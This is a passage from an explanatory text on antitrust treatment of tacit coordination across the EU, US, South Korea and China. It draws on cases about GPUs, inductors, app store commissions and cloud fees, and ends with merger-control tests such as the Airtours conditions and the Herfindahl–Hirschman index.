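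| Parallel conduct after rivals privately exchanged their plans | A strong plus factor, but the plaintiff must still prove an agreement | A concerted practice, unless the firms rebut the presumption |
| A private exchange of future prices, with no proven effect on the market | Usually not enough without an agreement on prices | Can be an infringement by object |

Parallel conduct alone is almost never enough to prove an infringement in either the EU or the United States, so EU law does not make an authority's case easier on every point. The main difference is how much an authority must prove once it has found contact between rivals.

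In the text messaging case, the AT&T executive's "heads up" message would probably not have been enough for the Commission either, since it must prove the concertation itself. But if the Commission had found minutes in which one carrier disclosed its next price increase, it would not have had to show that the others promised to follow. The carriers would have had to explain why the disclosure did not influence them. American customers with the same minutes would have had much better evidence than they did, but would still have needed to persuade a jury that the carriers had agreed.

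### Collective dominance

Article 102 could apply to tacit coordination because it forbids "one or more undertakings" to abuse a dominant position and does not require any contact between them. In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), the Court considered a group of shipping lines with more than 90% of the traffic on the routes they served between northern Europe and what was then Zaire. To drive out their main independent competitor, they scheduled "fighting ships" near its sailing dates, charged specially reduced rates and shared the resulting losses. The Court held that legally independent firms can be dominant together if, in economic terms, they act as a collective entity. They can be connected without an agreement, through other economic links that include the structure of the market.

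In *Laurent Piau* (2005), the EU's lower court set out three conditions for collective dominance, taken from merger review. Each firm must be able to see whether the others are keeping to a common policy, each must have a lasting incentive to keep to it, and competitors and customers must be unable to undermine it. Coordination in repeated games depends on largely the same conditions, so three chip makers could in principle meet them without communicating. In the case itself, the court found that FIFA, whose rules for football players' agents bound the clubs, held a collective dominant position but had not abused it.

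The main obstacle to using Article 102 against tacit coordination is proving abuse, since dominance alone is lawful. The treaty lists unfair selling prices as an abuse, and a tacitly coordinated price might qualify, but an authority would have to show that the price was both excessive compared with costs and unfair. If it did, it would face Turner's objection that it must then tell the firms what price they may charge. It could avoid that problem by treating the parallel pricing itself as the abuse, but Article 102 would then forbid the intelligent adaptation that the Court allows under Article 101.

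Collective dominance cases have mostly involved firms that already had formal links, and they have often involved the exclusion of a competitor. The Commission's 2009 guidance on its priorities under Article 102 covered only individually dominant firms. An authority might have more success against a practice that protects tacit coordination, such as several suppliers punishing customers who buy from a newcomer, than against the coordination itself. It could order the suppliers to stop punishing customers without setting the suppliers' prices.

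### South Korea's presumption of agreement

South Korea's competition statute requires an agreement, but since 1986 it has allowed the authorities to presume one. Under the original rule, the Korea Fair Trade Commission had to show only that firms had acted alike and that their conduct substantially restricted competition. The firms then had to prove that they had not agreed. Read literally, the rule covered most harmful tacit coordination.

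In a 2002 case about toilet paper, the Supreme Court held that the presumption fails if a leading firm sets its price independently and others copy it, unless the leader expected from past practice that they would follow. This exception is potentially very broad, since an experienced price leader usually does expect that.

The legislature rewrote the presumption in 2007, and the current version is Article 40(5) of the Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act, in force since December 2021. The Commission must now show a considerable probability that the firms acted jointly, whereas parallel conduct and harm used to be enough. The relevant factors are the product and market, the economic reasons for the conduct, its effects, and how often and in what way the firms had contact. This resembles how a US court weighs plus factors, except that it creates a formal presumption that the firms must rebut.

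The statute has a second route, which the legislature added after the Commission lost several cases about exchanges of information. In the best known, the Commission fined four instant noodle makers about 135 billion won in 2012 for coordinating price increases between 2001 and 2008. The Supreme Court overturned the decision in 2015. It accepted that the makers had exchanged price information, which could be strong evidence of an agreement, but held that an exchange alone did not prove one. Nongshim had most of the market, so smaller makers had their own reasons to follow its prices.

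The law now presumes that firms agreed if they raise prices or restrict output in parallel and have exchanged the information needed to do so. Exchanging information about prices or output can itself be an offence if it substantially restricts competition, though the Commission must still prove that the firms agreed to exchange it. A case like the noodle case would therefore be considerably easier for the Commission to win today.

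Japanese courts reached a similar position without a statutory presumption. In *Toshiba Chemical* (1995), a case about laminates for circuit boards, the Tokyo High Court held that a firm which exchanges information about a price increase with its rivals and then acts as they do is presumed to have reached an understanding with them, unless it shows that it decided independently.

### China's four factors

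China's Anti-Monopoly Law, under which officials investigated DRAM prices in 2018, prohibits agreements, decisions and "other concerted conduct" that restrict competition. The State Administration for Market Regulation's 2023 rules list four factors for identifying such conduct: whether the firms acted alike, whether they communicated or exchanged information, whether they can reasonably explain the similarity, and the market's structure and recent development. The rules do not specify how much weight each factor carries.

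The Supreme People's Court was more specific in an interpretation for private lawsuits, which took effect in July 2024. A plaintiff can offer preliminary evidence of parallel conduct, together with evidence that the firms communicated or that market conditions suggest concerted conduct. If this evidence makes concerted conduct fairly likely, the firms must give a reasonable explanation, for instance that each responded independently to a change in the market. If they can't, the court may find against them.

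The wording of the Chinese rule allows a court to infer concerted conduct without any evidence of contact. The EU test allows this too, but a firm can defeat the inference by offering one plausible alternative reason for its conduct. Under the Chinese rule, a firm must support its reason with evidence or a full explanation. It is unclear whether a firm could defend itself by saying that it kept prices high because it expected its rivals to retaliate. That is an independent reason, but accepting it would exempt tacit coordination.

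Chinese law presumes that three firms are dominant if together they hold at least three-quarters of a market, excluding any firm with less than a tenth. This presumption makes collective dominance easier to establish than in the EU, but the authority must still prove an abuse.

### Three hardware makers that cut output

Suppose companies A, B and C supply 90% of a computer component, with shares of 40%, 27% and 23%. Demand falls by 10%. On an investor call, A says that it will cut output by 15% and that the industry needs discipline. Within six weeks, B and C also announce cuts of 15%. A year later, demand has recovered and prices have risen by 50%, but none of the companies has restored its output. Investigators find no evidence of private contact between them.

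In the United States this would probably be lawful conscious parallelism, unless cutting alone would have been extremely dangerous for a company. It would probably be lawful in the EU too, because the slump explains why the cuts began and each company's expectations about its rivals could explain why they lasted. Under the Commission's guidelines a public announcement is not normally a concerted practice, but officials might search A's offices because of its call for discipline, as they did with the tyre makers.

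The Korea Fair Trade Commission could argue that identical cuts and a year of restraint made joint action considerably probable, but it would struggle without any contact between the companies. A Chinese court might be the most willing to ask the companies for an explanation. They could easily explain the first cuts by the fall in demand, but it would be harder to explain why all three were still holding back a year later, unless, for example, they had lost money in the slump and feared another.

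In a second version of this example, A's sales director told counterparts at B and C about the planned 15% cut a week before the investor call. They listened and said nothing.

| | Public statements only | Private warning as well |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably lawful | Strong evidence, but a plaintiff must still prove an agreement |
| European Union | Probably lawful | A concerted practice, unless B and C can rebut the presumption |
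| South Korea | Presumption of agreement unlikely | Agreement presumed from the exchange and the parallel cuts |
| China | The companies may have to explain their continued restraint | The companies will probably have to explain both the cuts and the restraint |

In the EU, B could not defend itself by showing that the slump would have forced it to cut output anyway, because that argument did not help Vodafone. B would have been safer if its manager had objected at once and kept a record of the objection. In the United States, B could still argue that it never promised A anything and would have made the same cut after hearing the investor call a week later, and a jury might well believe it.

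## Graphics chips, electronic components, app stores and cloud services

Real cases rarely contain evidence as clear as that private warning. Buyers who sued the two main makers of graphics chips obtained an email between senior executives, but it was about marketing. An electronics manufacturer that sued its suppliers had records of what the suppliers told one another in private meetings. Apple and Google, and later the largest cloud companies, publicly made similar changes to their terms, and authorities have mostly treated each company as a separate problem.

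### Matching launches of graphics cards

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that draw images on a screen and now also run many artificial intelligence systems. In the early 2000s Nvidia and its Canadian rival ATI were the leading makers of GPUs for personal computer graphics cards. AMD bought ATI in 2006. That November the Department of Justice sent Nvidia a subpoena about possible antitrust violations, and buyers began to sue within a week. By January 2009 they had filed more than 50 complaints against the company, according to Nvidia's annual report.

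The buyers alleged that the two companies had competed fiercely until late 2003, then slowed their releases and began to launch similar cards at nearly the same times and prices. An earlier version of their complaint had failed in September 2007, four months after *Twombly*. In *In Re Graphics Processing Units Antitrust Litigation*, Judge William Alsup (2007) explained that the earlier version had described the launches during the alleged conspiracy but had given no baseline for comparison. If the companies had always launched their cards together, doing so in 2004 would not suggest that anything had changed.

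The buyers then added launches from before and after the alleged conspiracy. These are some of the pairs they treated as comparable:

| Alleged period | Nvidia's card | ATI's card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | March 1998, $170 | February 1999, $229 | 11 months, $59 |
| Before | August 1999, $300 | July 2000, $399 | 10½ months, $99 |
| Before | February 2001, $500 | August 2001, $399 | 5½ months, $101 |
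| During | 14 April 2004, $499 | 4 May 2004, $499 | 20 days, same price |
| During | 4 May 2004, $399 | 4 May 2004, $399 | Same day, same price |
| After | 8 November 2006, $599 | 14 May 2007, $399 | 6 months, $200 |

On 7 November 2007 Alsup accepted the new complaint. He thought the shift resembled Souter's example of a complex, simultaneous change in pricing. The buyers admitted that they could not identify any meeting at which the companies had conspired, but Alsup did not require one, because conspirators keep their meetings secret. He gave the companies ten days to hand over everything they had given the government.

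The dates support the buyers' claims less well than the table suggests. Two of their main examples of matching prices, at $399 and about $200, date from March and April 2003, months before the conspiracy allegedly began. The buyers took the November 2006 launch as a sign that competition had returned once the companies were under investigation, but it came three weeks before Nvidia received its subpoena. The companies also complained that the buyers had left out two early pairs of cards that were released within two or three weeks of each other, and they objected to comparing launch prices many months apart, since electronics get cheaper over time. Alsup left these disputes to be decided on the evidence.

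Competition can also explain why two similar cards cost $399 on the same day. If one company expects its rival to charge $399, it will struggle to sell an equivalent card for $499. The alleged slowdown in releases would have been better evidence of coordination, because if only one company delays a better card, its rival has a chance to take the market. But the buyers could not prove that either card was late just because the two were released close together. They needed the companies' development schedules and the reasons for any delay.

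### What the email added

The companies produced about nine million documents, according to Softpedia's *NVIDIA and ATI Have Been Lying to Us*. *GPU Plaintiffs Provide Incriminating E-Mail* (Coe, 7 July 2008) reports that the buyers' lawyers had recently presented one of them at a hearing. In this 2002 email, Dan Vivoli, Nvidia's senior vice president of marketing, told Dave Orton, ATI's president, that "we should work harder together on the marketing front". Vivoli mentioned that the two had already talked about this, described a "common goal" of making their category respected, and blamed their low share prices on a lack of respect.

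Alsup said a jury would like to see the email, Softpedia reported. He also refused to help the companies keep their documents secret. According to PCR's *Email between AMD and Nvidia emerges, leading Judge to lambast firms* (2008), he told the buyers' lawyer that even if a document was under seal and contained the recipe for Coke, the lawyer could still "blurt it out".

Vivoli's email showed that the executives had spoken to each other, which launch dates could not have shown. It also showed that a senior Nvidia manager regarded low share prices as a problem the two rivals should work on together. This makes an agreement somewhat more plausible. However, Vivoli proposed no price or launch date in the passages that became public, and rivals can lawfully promote a whole category of product, as dairy farmers do with milk. The email was also written at least ten months before the alleged conspiracy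 began. A record of the earlier conversations, or a later message about a particular card, would have been much stronger evidence. If this was the best of nine million documents, the case was probably weak, although the buyers had not finished preparing for trial.

### A small class and a small settlement

The buyers had a larger problem establishing whom they could represent. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in a similar position, so they need evidence that applies to the whole group. On 18 July 2008 Alsup rejected the proposed class of indirect purchasers, many of whom had bought computers containing the chips. He limited the direct purchasers to individuals who had bought graphics cards from Nvidia's or ATI's websites between December 2002 and November 2007. This excluded computer makers, which bought far more chips at prices they negotiated themselves. PCR reported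 that AMD's lawyer had accused the buyers' financial expert of "little more than economic sophistry".

Alsup refused to pause the case while the direct purchasers appealed (Coe, 2008, *Judge Won't Put Brakes On GPU Antitrust Case*). Nvidia settled in September, paying $850,000 into a $1.7 million fund for the website customers and $112,500 to the indirect purchasers named in the suits. Smalley (2008), in *Nvidia settles GPU antitrust class action case*, assumed that AMD would pay the other half of the fund.

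These sums are weak evidence of whether the companies conspired, because so few sales were still at stake. The government's decision to close its investigation is better evidence. The Department of Justice told Nvidia of the closure on 10 October 2008, having made no specific allegations against the company. Prosecutors had read the company's documents and could have offered immunity to a witness. They may have suspected more than they could prove, but the public record contains no good evidence of a cartel.

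### Inductor makers and their private meetings

Flextronics, which makes electronic devices for other companies, had much better evidence about its suppliers' contacts. It buys inductors, small coils that store energy in a magnetic field and smooth the current in a circuit. Flextronics alleged that Panasonic and six other producers fixed inductor prices from 2003 to 2017. The Ninth Circuit's *Flextronics International USA, Inc. v. Panasonic Holdings Corporation* (2023) revived the suit after a trial judge dismissed it. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but it shows what kind of allegations can survive a motion to dismiss.

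Flextronics needed several attempts at its complaint. Other buyers had sued first, and their complaint failed partly because it relied on average prices for the whole market, which can stay steady while one producer cuts the price of a part and another raises it. Hausfeld notes that an earlier version of Flextronics' own complaint did not allege parallel pricing at all. The company argued that alleging rigged bids was enough, but the judge disagreed.

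For its fourth amended complaint, Flextronics had an economist, Russell Lamb, analyse the $750 million of inductors it had bought from the alleged conspirators. Lamb found that the prices of certain inductors from Murata, Taiyo Yuden and TDK always moved in parallel and hardly changed over 15 years. Flextronics had not bought enough comparable parts from the other four companies for a statistical analysis, so it offered 14 examples in which one of those four had charged about the same as Murata, Taiyo Yuden or TDK for the same type of inductor in the same month. It also alleged that on three occasions TDK knew Panasonic's price when quoting to a customer and did not go below it.

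The trial judge thought this evidence too weak, especially as Murata, Taiyo Yuden and TDK were by then out of the case. The appeals court held that prices need only be similar and reasonably close in time. That standard is lenient when there are few examples, because some prices can match by chance. If unrelated sellers' prices matched in one of every 100 comparisons, someone who searched 1,400 comparisons would expect to find 14 matches. Three quotes that never undercut Panasonic are also weak evidence, because a seller equally likely to quote higher or lower would produce three such quotes one time in eight. How TDK learned Panasonic's price matters more. TDK might have heard it from a customer, as pulp producers heard rivals' prices from paper makers, or from Panasonic.

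The court then accepted five plus factors:

| Plus factor | An example of what Flextronics alleged |
|---|---|
| Invitations to collude | In 2008 the chairman of a Japanese trade association told its components committee that it was "not the time to reduce prices" |
| Consciousness of guilt | In 2012 a Panasonic employee acknowledged that past exchanges about customers would now count as a compliance violation |
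| Overlapping conspiracies | Panasonic had asked the Department of Justice for amnesty over the prices of capacitors and resistors |
| Exchange of confidential plans | In 2007 Murata and Sagami told their rivals how much revenue growth they forecast for that year |
| Market structure | Five producers had over 80% of the market in 2004 and over 66% in 2016 |

The exchange of plans was the most important of these. Representatives of nine corporate groups met privately through the association, JEITA, and shared confidential information about their own companies, including forecasts. The musical instrument makers, by contrast, had held their discussions at trade shows open to thousands of people and the press. Flextronics could also identify what the rivals had told one another, which answered the objection that had defeated the DRAM buyers a year earlier.

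At one meeting the producers discussed "cost-down" requests, in which customers ask for lower prices. A supplier that doesn't know how its rivals will respond to such a request has to worry that one of them will agree to it and win the order. If the rivals say in advance that they will refuse, the supplier has much less reason to worry. The court thought such discussions were hard to reconcile with each company acting alone. They would also put the companies at legal risk under EU law.

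In April 2014 a Taiyo Yuden employee asked the other producers to agree on a figure used in the industry's estimates of average selling prices. A Tokin representative replied that he would follow TDK's recommendation. The association's rules forbade members to discuss the figure with one another. Agreeing on this statistic would not have fixed any customer's price, but the exchange shows rivals asking for a common position and at least one promising to follow.

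Evidence that participants worried about the law also strengthens the case. An employee of United Chemi-Con, a capacitor maker, sent superiors notes of a 2005 association meeting with a warning: "In North America, these sorts of meetings are completely prohibited". People may be this cautious about meetings that turn out to be lawful, but few would write this about an ordinary discussion of technical standards.

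Panasonic's amnesty applications for capacitors and resistors are ambiguous evidence of whether producers also fixed inductor prices. The capacitor conspiracy ran from 1997 to 2014, and the complaint alleged that the producers held meetings about capacitors, resistors and inductors in tandem. People who fixed capacitor and resistor prices could plausibly have discussed inductor prices too. But a company confessing to two cartels has a strong incentive to confess to any others it knows about before a rival does.

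The market's structure adds the least to the case for collusion. Flextronics alleged high barriers to entry, but hundreds of Chinese manufacturers had entered during the period, according to the trial judge's ruling on the earlier class complaint. Their entry gives some support to the idea that prices were high enough to attract newcomers, and Posner listed a shrinking share for the market leaders as a possible sign of collusion. But the new entrants would also have made a cartel harder to maintain.

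### The 30% commission in app stores

App store commissions are public, so Apple and Google can learn each other's rates without communicating. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 and kept 30% of the price of each paid app. That October, Google announced that developers on its Android store would also receive 70%, although it initially planned to give the other 30% to mobile networks and payment firms. The two companies had different costs but chose the same rate, which looks like a focal point of the kind Schelling described. Both later applied the rate to digital goods sold inside apps.

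| Change | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 15% on subscriptions after the first year | June 2016 | January 2018 |
| 15% for smaller developers | January 2021 | July 2021, on every developer's first $1 million a year |
| 15% on subscriptions from the first day | Not general | January 2022 |
| 26% standard rate in South Korea when a developer uses another payment system | June 2022 | December 2021 |

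Apple's and Google's discounts for small developers had much the same cause. In August 2020 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued both companies on the same day over their commissions and payment rules, and politicians in several countries were already criticising the stores. Apple announced its discount that November and Google followed in March. Google had plenty of time to study Apple's terms, but it chose different ones. A developer with steady sales of $2 million a year was too large for Apple's discount and paid $600,000 in commission. Google charged the same developer 15% on the first million and 30% on the second, or $450,000.

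The Korean rates are more suspicious. A 2021 law required both stores to let developers use other payment systems, which explains why both changed their rules but not why each then cut its 30% commission by four percentage points. A developer that paid a card processor about 4% would save nothing by leaving either store's payment system. Both companies may have calculated the usual cost of processing a payment, or Apple may have copied Google's discount, which had been public for months. Either would explain the match without any private contact.

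Apple and Google can both charge high app store commissions without coordinating, even tacitly. Suppose a developer sells $100 of digital goods to iPhone users and $60 to Android users. If Google cuts its commission from 30% to 20%, the developer keeps $6 more but still needs Apple's store to reach the iPhone users. Google has given up $6 and taken no sales from Apple. Each company has little to gain from undercutting the other, at least in the short run, so it can charge a high commission whatever the other does.

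Lower commissions might eventually lead to cheaper or better apps and persuade people to change phones. But few people compare app prices when choosing a phone, and Apple long prevented developers from telling users inside an app about cheaper offers elsewhere.

### Why authorities pursue Apple and Google separately

In June 2022 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Apple and Google had an effective duopoly in mobile operating systems, app stores and browsers. This meant that phone users and developers had little choice, but the CMA did not find that the two companies had coordinated their commissions. In October 2025 it gave each company "strategic market status", which lets the CMA set rules for a powerful firm without first proving that the firm broke the law. In February 2026 both companies offered commitments on how they review and rank apps, but these did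 not change commission levels.

In its March 2025 report on mobile browsers, the CMA found one arrangement that directly reduced competition between Apple and Google. Google paid Apple a share of the search revenue it earned through Chrome on iPhones. Apple therefore still earned money from users who left Safari for Chrome, and had less reason to keep them. Miller and Weinberg estimated a similar effect for the beer companies, which behaved as if each received part of the other's profit, but Apple actually received a share of Google's revenue under a contract.

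Cases against a single firm are usually easier for authorities and plaintiffs. They can argue that Apple controls the only practical route to iPhone users without proving an agreement or showing that Apple and Google watch and punish each other. They can also ask for specific changes, such as letting developers link to their own websites, and avoid Turner's objection that a court cannot order a firm to ignore its rivals.

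In March 2024, the European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion for stopping music services from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. Since that month, the Digital Markets Act has imposed duties on Apple and Google as "gatekeepers". In March 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary view that Google's app store rules broke the Act, and in April it fined Apple a further €500 million for restricting how app developers in general could tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere.

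American courts reached different results for Apple and Google, whose app stores charged the same headline commission. In 2021 a judge rejected most of Epic's claims against Apple, though she ordered it to let developers direct users to other ways of paying. In December 2023 a jury found that Google had an illegal monopoly. The results differed partly because Google had made agreements with phone makers and developers that discouraged rival stores, while Apple had never allowed such stores on the iPhone.

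Apple then charged up to 27% on purchases that users made through the outside links. In April 2025 the judge held it in contempt and forbade any commission on them. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling that December but did not rule out Apple charging some commission. The Department of Justice also sued Apple in March 2024 for monopolising smartphones.

Google's case led to a larger change in price. In March 2026, as part of a settlement with Epic, Google announced a standard commission of 20% on in-app purchases, with a separate charge for developers who also use its payment system. Apple did not match this in the United States at the time. Apple would have had much more reason to respond to the cut if the two companies had been keeping commissions high together than if each store was a separate monopoly.

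In October 2025, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal held that Apple's commissions were excessive and unfair, in a claim on behalf of about 36 million consumers and businesses. It estimated that a fair commission for distributing apps was 17.5%, and assumed that developers had passed half of the overcharge on to users. On a £10 app with a 30% commission, the overcharge would be £1.25 and the user's share about 63p. Apple disputed the ruling and sought to appeal. Such estimates are inevitably rough, but the tribunal had to make one for only a single company, and did not have to decide how Apple would have behaved if it had ignored Google.

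### Three cloud companies drop their exit fees

Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage, and usually charge customers to move data out. At Amazon's list prices in early 2024, moving out 100 terabytes cost roughly $8,000. On 11 January 2024, Google said it would waive these fees for customers who were leaving its cloud altogether. Amazon announced a similar waiver on 5 March, and Microsoft did so on 13 March.

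These waivers helped customers, though an investigator who looked only for similar moves at about the same time would flag them. Cloud companies that wanted to protect one another's business would have kept the fees, because a customer who can leave cheaply is easier for a rival to win. The order of events also looks like ordinary competition. Google, the smallest of the three, acted first and had the most to gain from customers who switched. Its waiver then made Amazon and Microsoft less attractive to customers who worried about being locked in.

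EU law gave all three another reason for their waivers. The Data Act, a regulation on access to data, entered into force on the day of Google's announcement. It at first limits charges for switching cloud provider to cost, and bans them from 12 January 2027. Amazon said its waiver followed the direction set by the Act.

The Data Act explains the direction of the change better than its timing or scope. Most of its rules did not apply until September 2025, and the full ban was three years away, yet all three companies acted within nine weeks. They also offered the waivers worldwide, although the Act protects only customers in the EU. They may have hoped to impress the CMA, which had begun investigating these fees in October 2023. The waivers also cost them little, since few customers leave a cloud provider completely. The law was therefore a common shock, but competition and pressure from other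 inquiries probably determined when the companies acted and how far they went.

In 2025, the three companies responded differently to another of the Act's rules, which limits what providers may charge customers who use several clouds at once and keep moving data between them. When the rule was about to apply, Google made such transfers free in the EU and the UK, Microsoft offered them at cost to EU customers, and Amazon offered EU customers reduced rates on request. The offers were largely confined to Europe, and their different terms show that a shared legal deadline can lead companies to act at the same time but in different ways.

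### What the UK cloud inquiry found

The CMA's inquiry, which ended on 31 July 2025, found that competition in UK cloud services was not working well, but its reasons had little to do with coordination. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of customer spending on cloud infrastructure, and Google was a distant third. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year, and technical differences made moving difficult. Despite waivers for departing customers, data transfer fees still discouraged customers from using more than one cloud.

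The inquiry also found that Microsoft harmed competition by charging Amazon and Google more to use some of its software, such as Windows Server, than it effectively charged its own cloud customers. One would expect the opposite from firms that were coordinating tacitly. Microsoft was using its strength in software to raise two rivals' costs, and both complained to regulators.

The inquiry panel recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status in cloud services, but did not impose remedies itself. In March 2026 the CMA took a narrower course and announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, while Amazon and Microsoft promised further steps on data transfer fees and on making their services work with others. The European Commission had opened investigations in November 2025 into whether the two companies' cloud services should count as gatekeepers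 under the Digital Markets Act. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has been examining Microsoft's cloud and software licensing since late 2024.

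## Merger control and market investigations

In a market investigation, an authority examines how a market works and does not have to show that firms conspired. The Competition and Markets Authority spent almost two years investigating cloud services in this way without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Merger control does not require proof of an agreement either. In the US, Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and the EU merger regulation forbids those that would significantly impede it. When two rivals want to combine, an authority therefore assesses how the firms in the market will probably behave afterwards. If it expects them to hold back output because each is watching the others, it can oppose the deal, even though the same conduct would be lawful under the Sherman Act or Article 101.

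Evidence that is weak in a conspiracy case can be strong in a merger review. Judge White thought the memory makers' earlier cartel made a second conspiracy slightly more likely, but not likely enough. The International Competition Network's *ICN Recommended Practices for Merger Analysis* (2025), guidance from an association of competition authorities, treats past coordination, explicit or tacit, as strong evidence that a market is susceptible to it. Even a failed attempt can count, because the merger may remove the reason it failed. Concentration and standard products also matter more in merger review than as plus factors in conspiracy cases, because a merger authority doesn't need to distinguish tacit coordination from an agreement.

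### Package holidays and the Airtours conditions

The drawback of merger control is that the authority must predict how firms will behave. In 1999 the European Commission blocked a merger between Airtours and First Choice, both of which sold package holidays in Britain. It expected the three large operators that would remain (the merged firm, Thomson and Thomas Cook) to put fewer holidays on sale. In *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, annulled the decision. This was the first time an EU court had overturned a merger prohibition, according to *Case T-342/99 Airtours v. Commission*.

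The court accepted that the Commission could block a merger because it would lead to tacit coordination. But the Commission had to establish three conditions, which the court later applied to collective dominance in *Laurent Piau*, and the court found that it had established none of them.

| Condition | Why package holidays failed it |
|---|---|
| Each firm can see quickly and precisely enough what the others are doing | An operator's capacity was the sum of many separate choices of resort, hotel, flight and date, made more than a year ahead |
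| Retaliation deters firms from breaking ranks | An operator that noticed a rival's extra holidays could add only late and unattractive ones of its own, or wait a year |
| Outsiders and customers cannot undermine the coordination | Hundreds of small operators could expand, and holidaymakers could buy from them |

*Court annuls Commission decision to refuse to authorise Airtours/First Choice merger* (Agence Europe, 2002) reported that the Commission had not shown that the three operators would have an incentive to stop competing with each other. The judgment made such cases much harder to bring because the court tested each step of the Commission's prediction against the facts.

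In the next major case, Sony and BMG notified the Commission in January 2004 of a plan to combine their recorded music businesses, which would reduce the number of major record companies from five to four. The Commission approved it, partly because the discounts that each company gave retailers were hard for the others to see. Impala, an association of independent labels, challenged the approval and won in the lower court in 2006. The court thought that someone who knew the industry could work out the discounts from public prices and the usual trade practices.

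The Court of Justice set that ruling aside in *Bertelsmann AG and Sony Corporation of America v Independent Music Publishers* (2008), usually called *Impala*. It endorsed the three Airtours conditions in substance, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *European Court of Justice Overturns CFI's Impala Judgment*, but objected to how the lower court had used them. In the Court's view, a judge should first set out how the firms might plausibly coordinate and then ask whether it would work, rather than ask in the abstract whether the market is transparent.

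This matters because firms need different information for different schemes. Record companies coordinating on wholesale prices would have to detect one another's secret discounts, while companies that avoided one another's artists would only need to see who had signed whom. Crowell & Moring's *European Court Issues Landmark Judgment on Mergers in Concentrated Markets* interprets the ruling as a return to a high burden of proof. That is right in practice, although the Court also said that the Commission needs no stronger evidence to block a merger than to approve one.

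### What the concentration index measures

Authorities need a quicker way to decide which mergers deserve this much work, and they usually start with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. In 2018, three firms had roughly 48%, 24% and 24% of the DRAM market. The squares of those shares add 2,304 + 576 + 576 = 3,456 points to the index, and the firms that share the last 4% can add at most 16 more.

A merger between firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. If the two smaller firms merge, the index rises by 2 × 24 × 24 = 1,152, to 4,608. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

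| Shares of the main firms | Index | Effective number of firms | δ needed if capacity is limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 24, 24 | 3,456 | 2.9 | 0.48 |
| 48, 48 (the two smaller merge) | 4,608 | 2.2 | 0.48 |
| 72, 24 (the largest buys one of the others) | 5,760 | 1.7 | 0.72 |

The last column uses the earlier model, in which the required δ equals the largest firm's share of capacity, and assumes that firms' shares of sales and capacity are the same. In this model, the merger that raises the index most also makes coordination hardest, because a firm with 72% has little to fear from its one sizeable rival. That merger would still be more alarming, since such a firm could raise prices on its own. A merger of the two smaller firms leaves the required δ unchanged. But if capacity is unlimited, going from three firms to two lowers the required δ from 2/3 to 1/2, and two equal firms should also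 find it easier to settle on how to share the market.

A large increase in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a good reason to examine a merger closely, but it doesn't show whether the danger is coordination or one firm's own market power. The index also doesn't measure secret discounts, spare capacity or new entrants. Airtours had 21% of its market and First Choice 11%, and the large operators together had 79%, according to Quimbee's *Airtours v. Commission*. With Thomson at 27% and Thomas Cook at 20%, a merger of Airtours and First Choice would have raised the large firms' contribution to the index from 1,691 points to 2,153. That increase would have justified a close look, yet the Commission could not show how the firms would coordinate.

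### American and European guidelines

The US agencies give the index much more weight. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the FTC and the Department of Justice consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. If a merger leads to such a market and raises the index by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that it may harm competition, including by making coordination more likely. They may also conclude that coordination is more likely if firms with a substantial share of the market have coordinated or tried to, or if the merger eliminates a maverick, a firm that has disrupted coordination in the past or has an unusual incentive to do so. If none of these conditions is met, the agencies consider how easily firms can observe one another, how quickly they respond, and whether their interests are aligned.

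The merging firms can rebut the presumption. In 2001 a federal appeals court blocked Heinz's purchase of Beech-Nut, which would have left two makers of jarred baby food in the United States, because the companies had not shown why the remaining two would find it hard to coordinate. Three years later the FTC failed to stop Arch Coal from buying a rival's mines in Wyoming. The market was fairly concentrated, but producers made confidential bids for contracts of different lengths, and the judge did not see how they would monitor one another.

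Authorities disagree about whether they must show that firms could detect and punish cheating. Some must show this in every case, as the Commission must under *Airtours*. According to the International Competition Network, others consider the question only when the merging firms raise it, because they believe tacit coordination can occur without detection or punishment. That belief is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which a firm that fears no response will cheat. A better argument for not requiring proof in every case is that managers know ways of monitoring one another that outsiders would not think of.

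After the change of government in Washington, FTC chairman Ferguson (2025) told staff in *Merger Guidelines* that the 2023 guidelines still applied, and the FTC quoted him as saying that "stability is good for the enforcement agencies". The agencies do not appear to have replaced the guidelines since. The public inquiry they opened in February 2026 concerns collaborations among competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

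On 7 December 2026 the European Commission adopted new guidelines for mergers notified after 1 January 2027. They replace the 2004 and 2008 guidelines and update the guidance on coordination (EUbusiness, *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities*, 2026). The draft the Commission published for comment in April, *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), keeps the Airtours conditions but makes each easier to meet.

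Under the draft, the Commission looks at whether a merger creates conditions conducive to coordination, and does not try to predict that coordination will occur. The draft describes following a market leader's price increases or product launches as one of the easiest ways to coordinate, and one that requires less exchange of information. It says that firms with different costs or capacities can coordinate too, and that a return to normal competition is usually enough of a deterrent, so the Commission need not find a special punishment. In a growing, innovative market, firms might coordinate by delaying new products or investing less, which is the kind of restraint that DRAM buyers allege.

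That last point may be hard to defend in court, because guidelines cannot change the law and *Impala* still requires a plausible account of how the firms would coordinate. The draft is closer to the American guidelines in what it counts as evidence, but it has no presumption like theirs. It treats a market with an index above 2,000 as highly concentrated, and it lists combinations of shares and index levels that seldom raise concern. According to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*, these include mergers with a combined share below 25%, and those with a combined share below 50% that add fewer than 150 points to the index. The merger of the two 24% firms would not qualify under any of the listed combinations.

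### Two disk drive mergers at once

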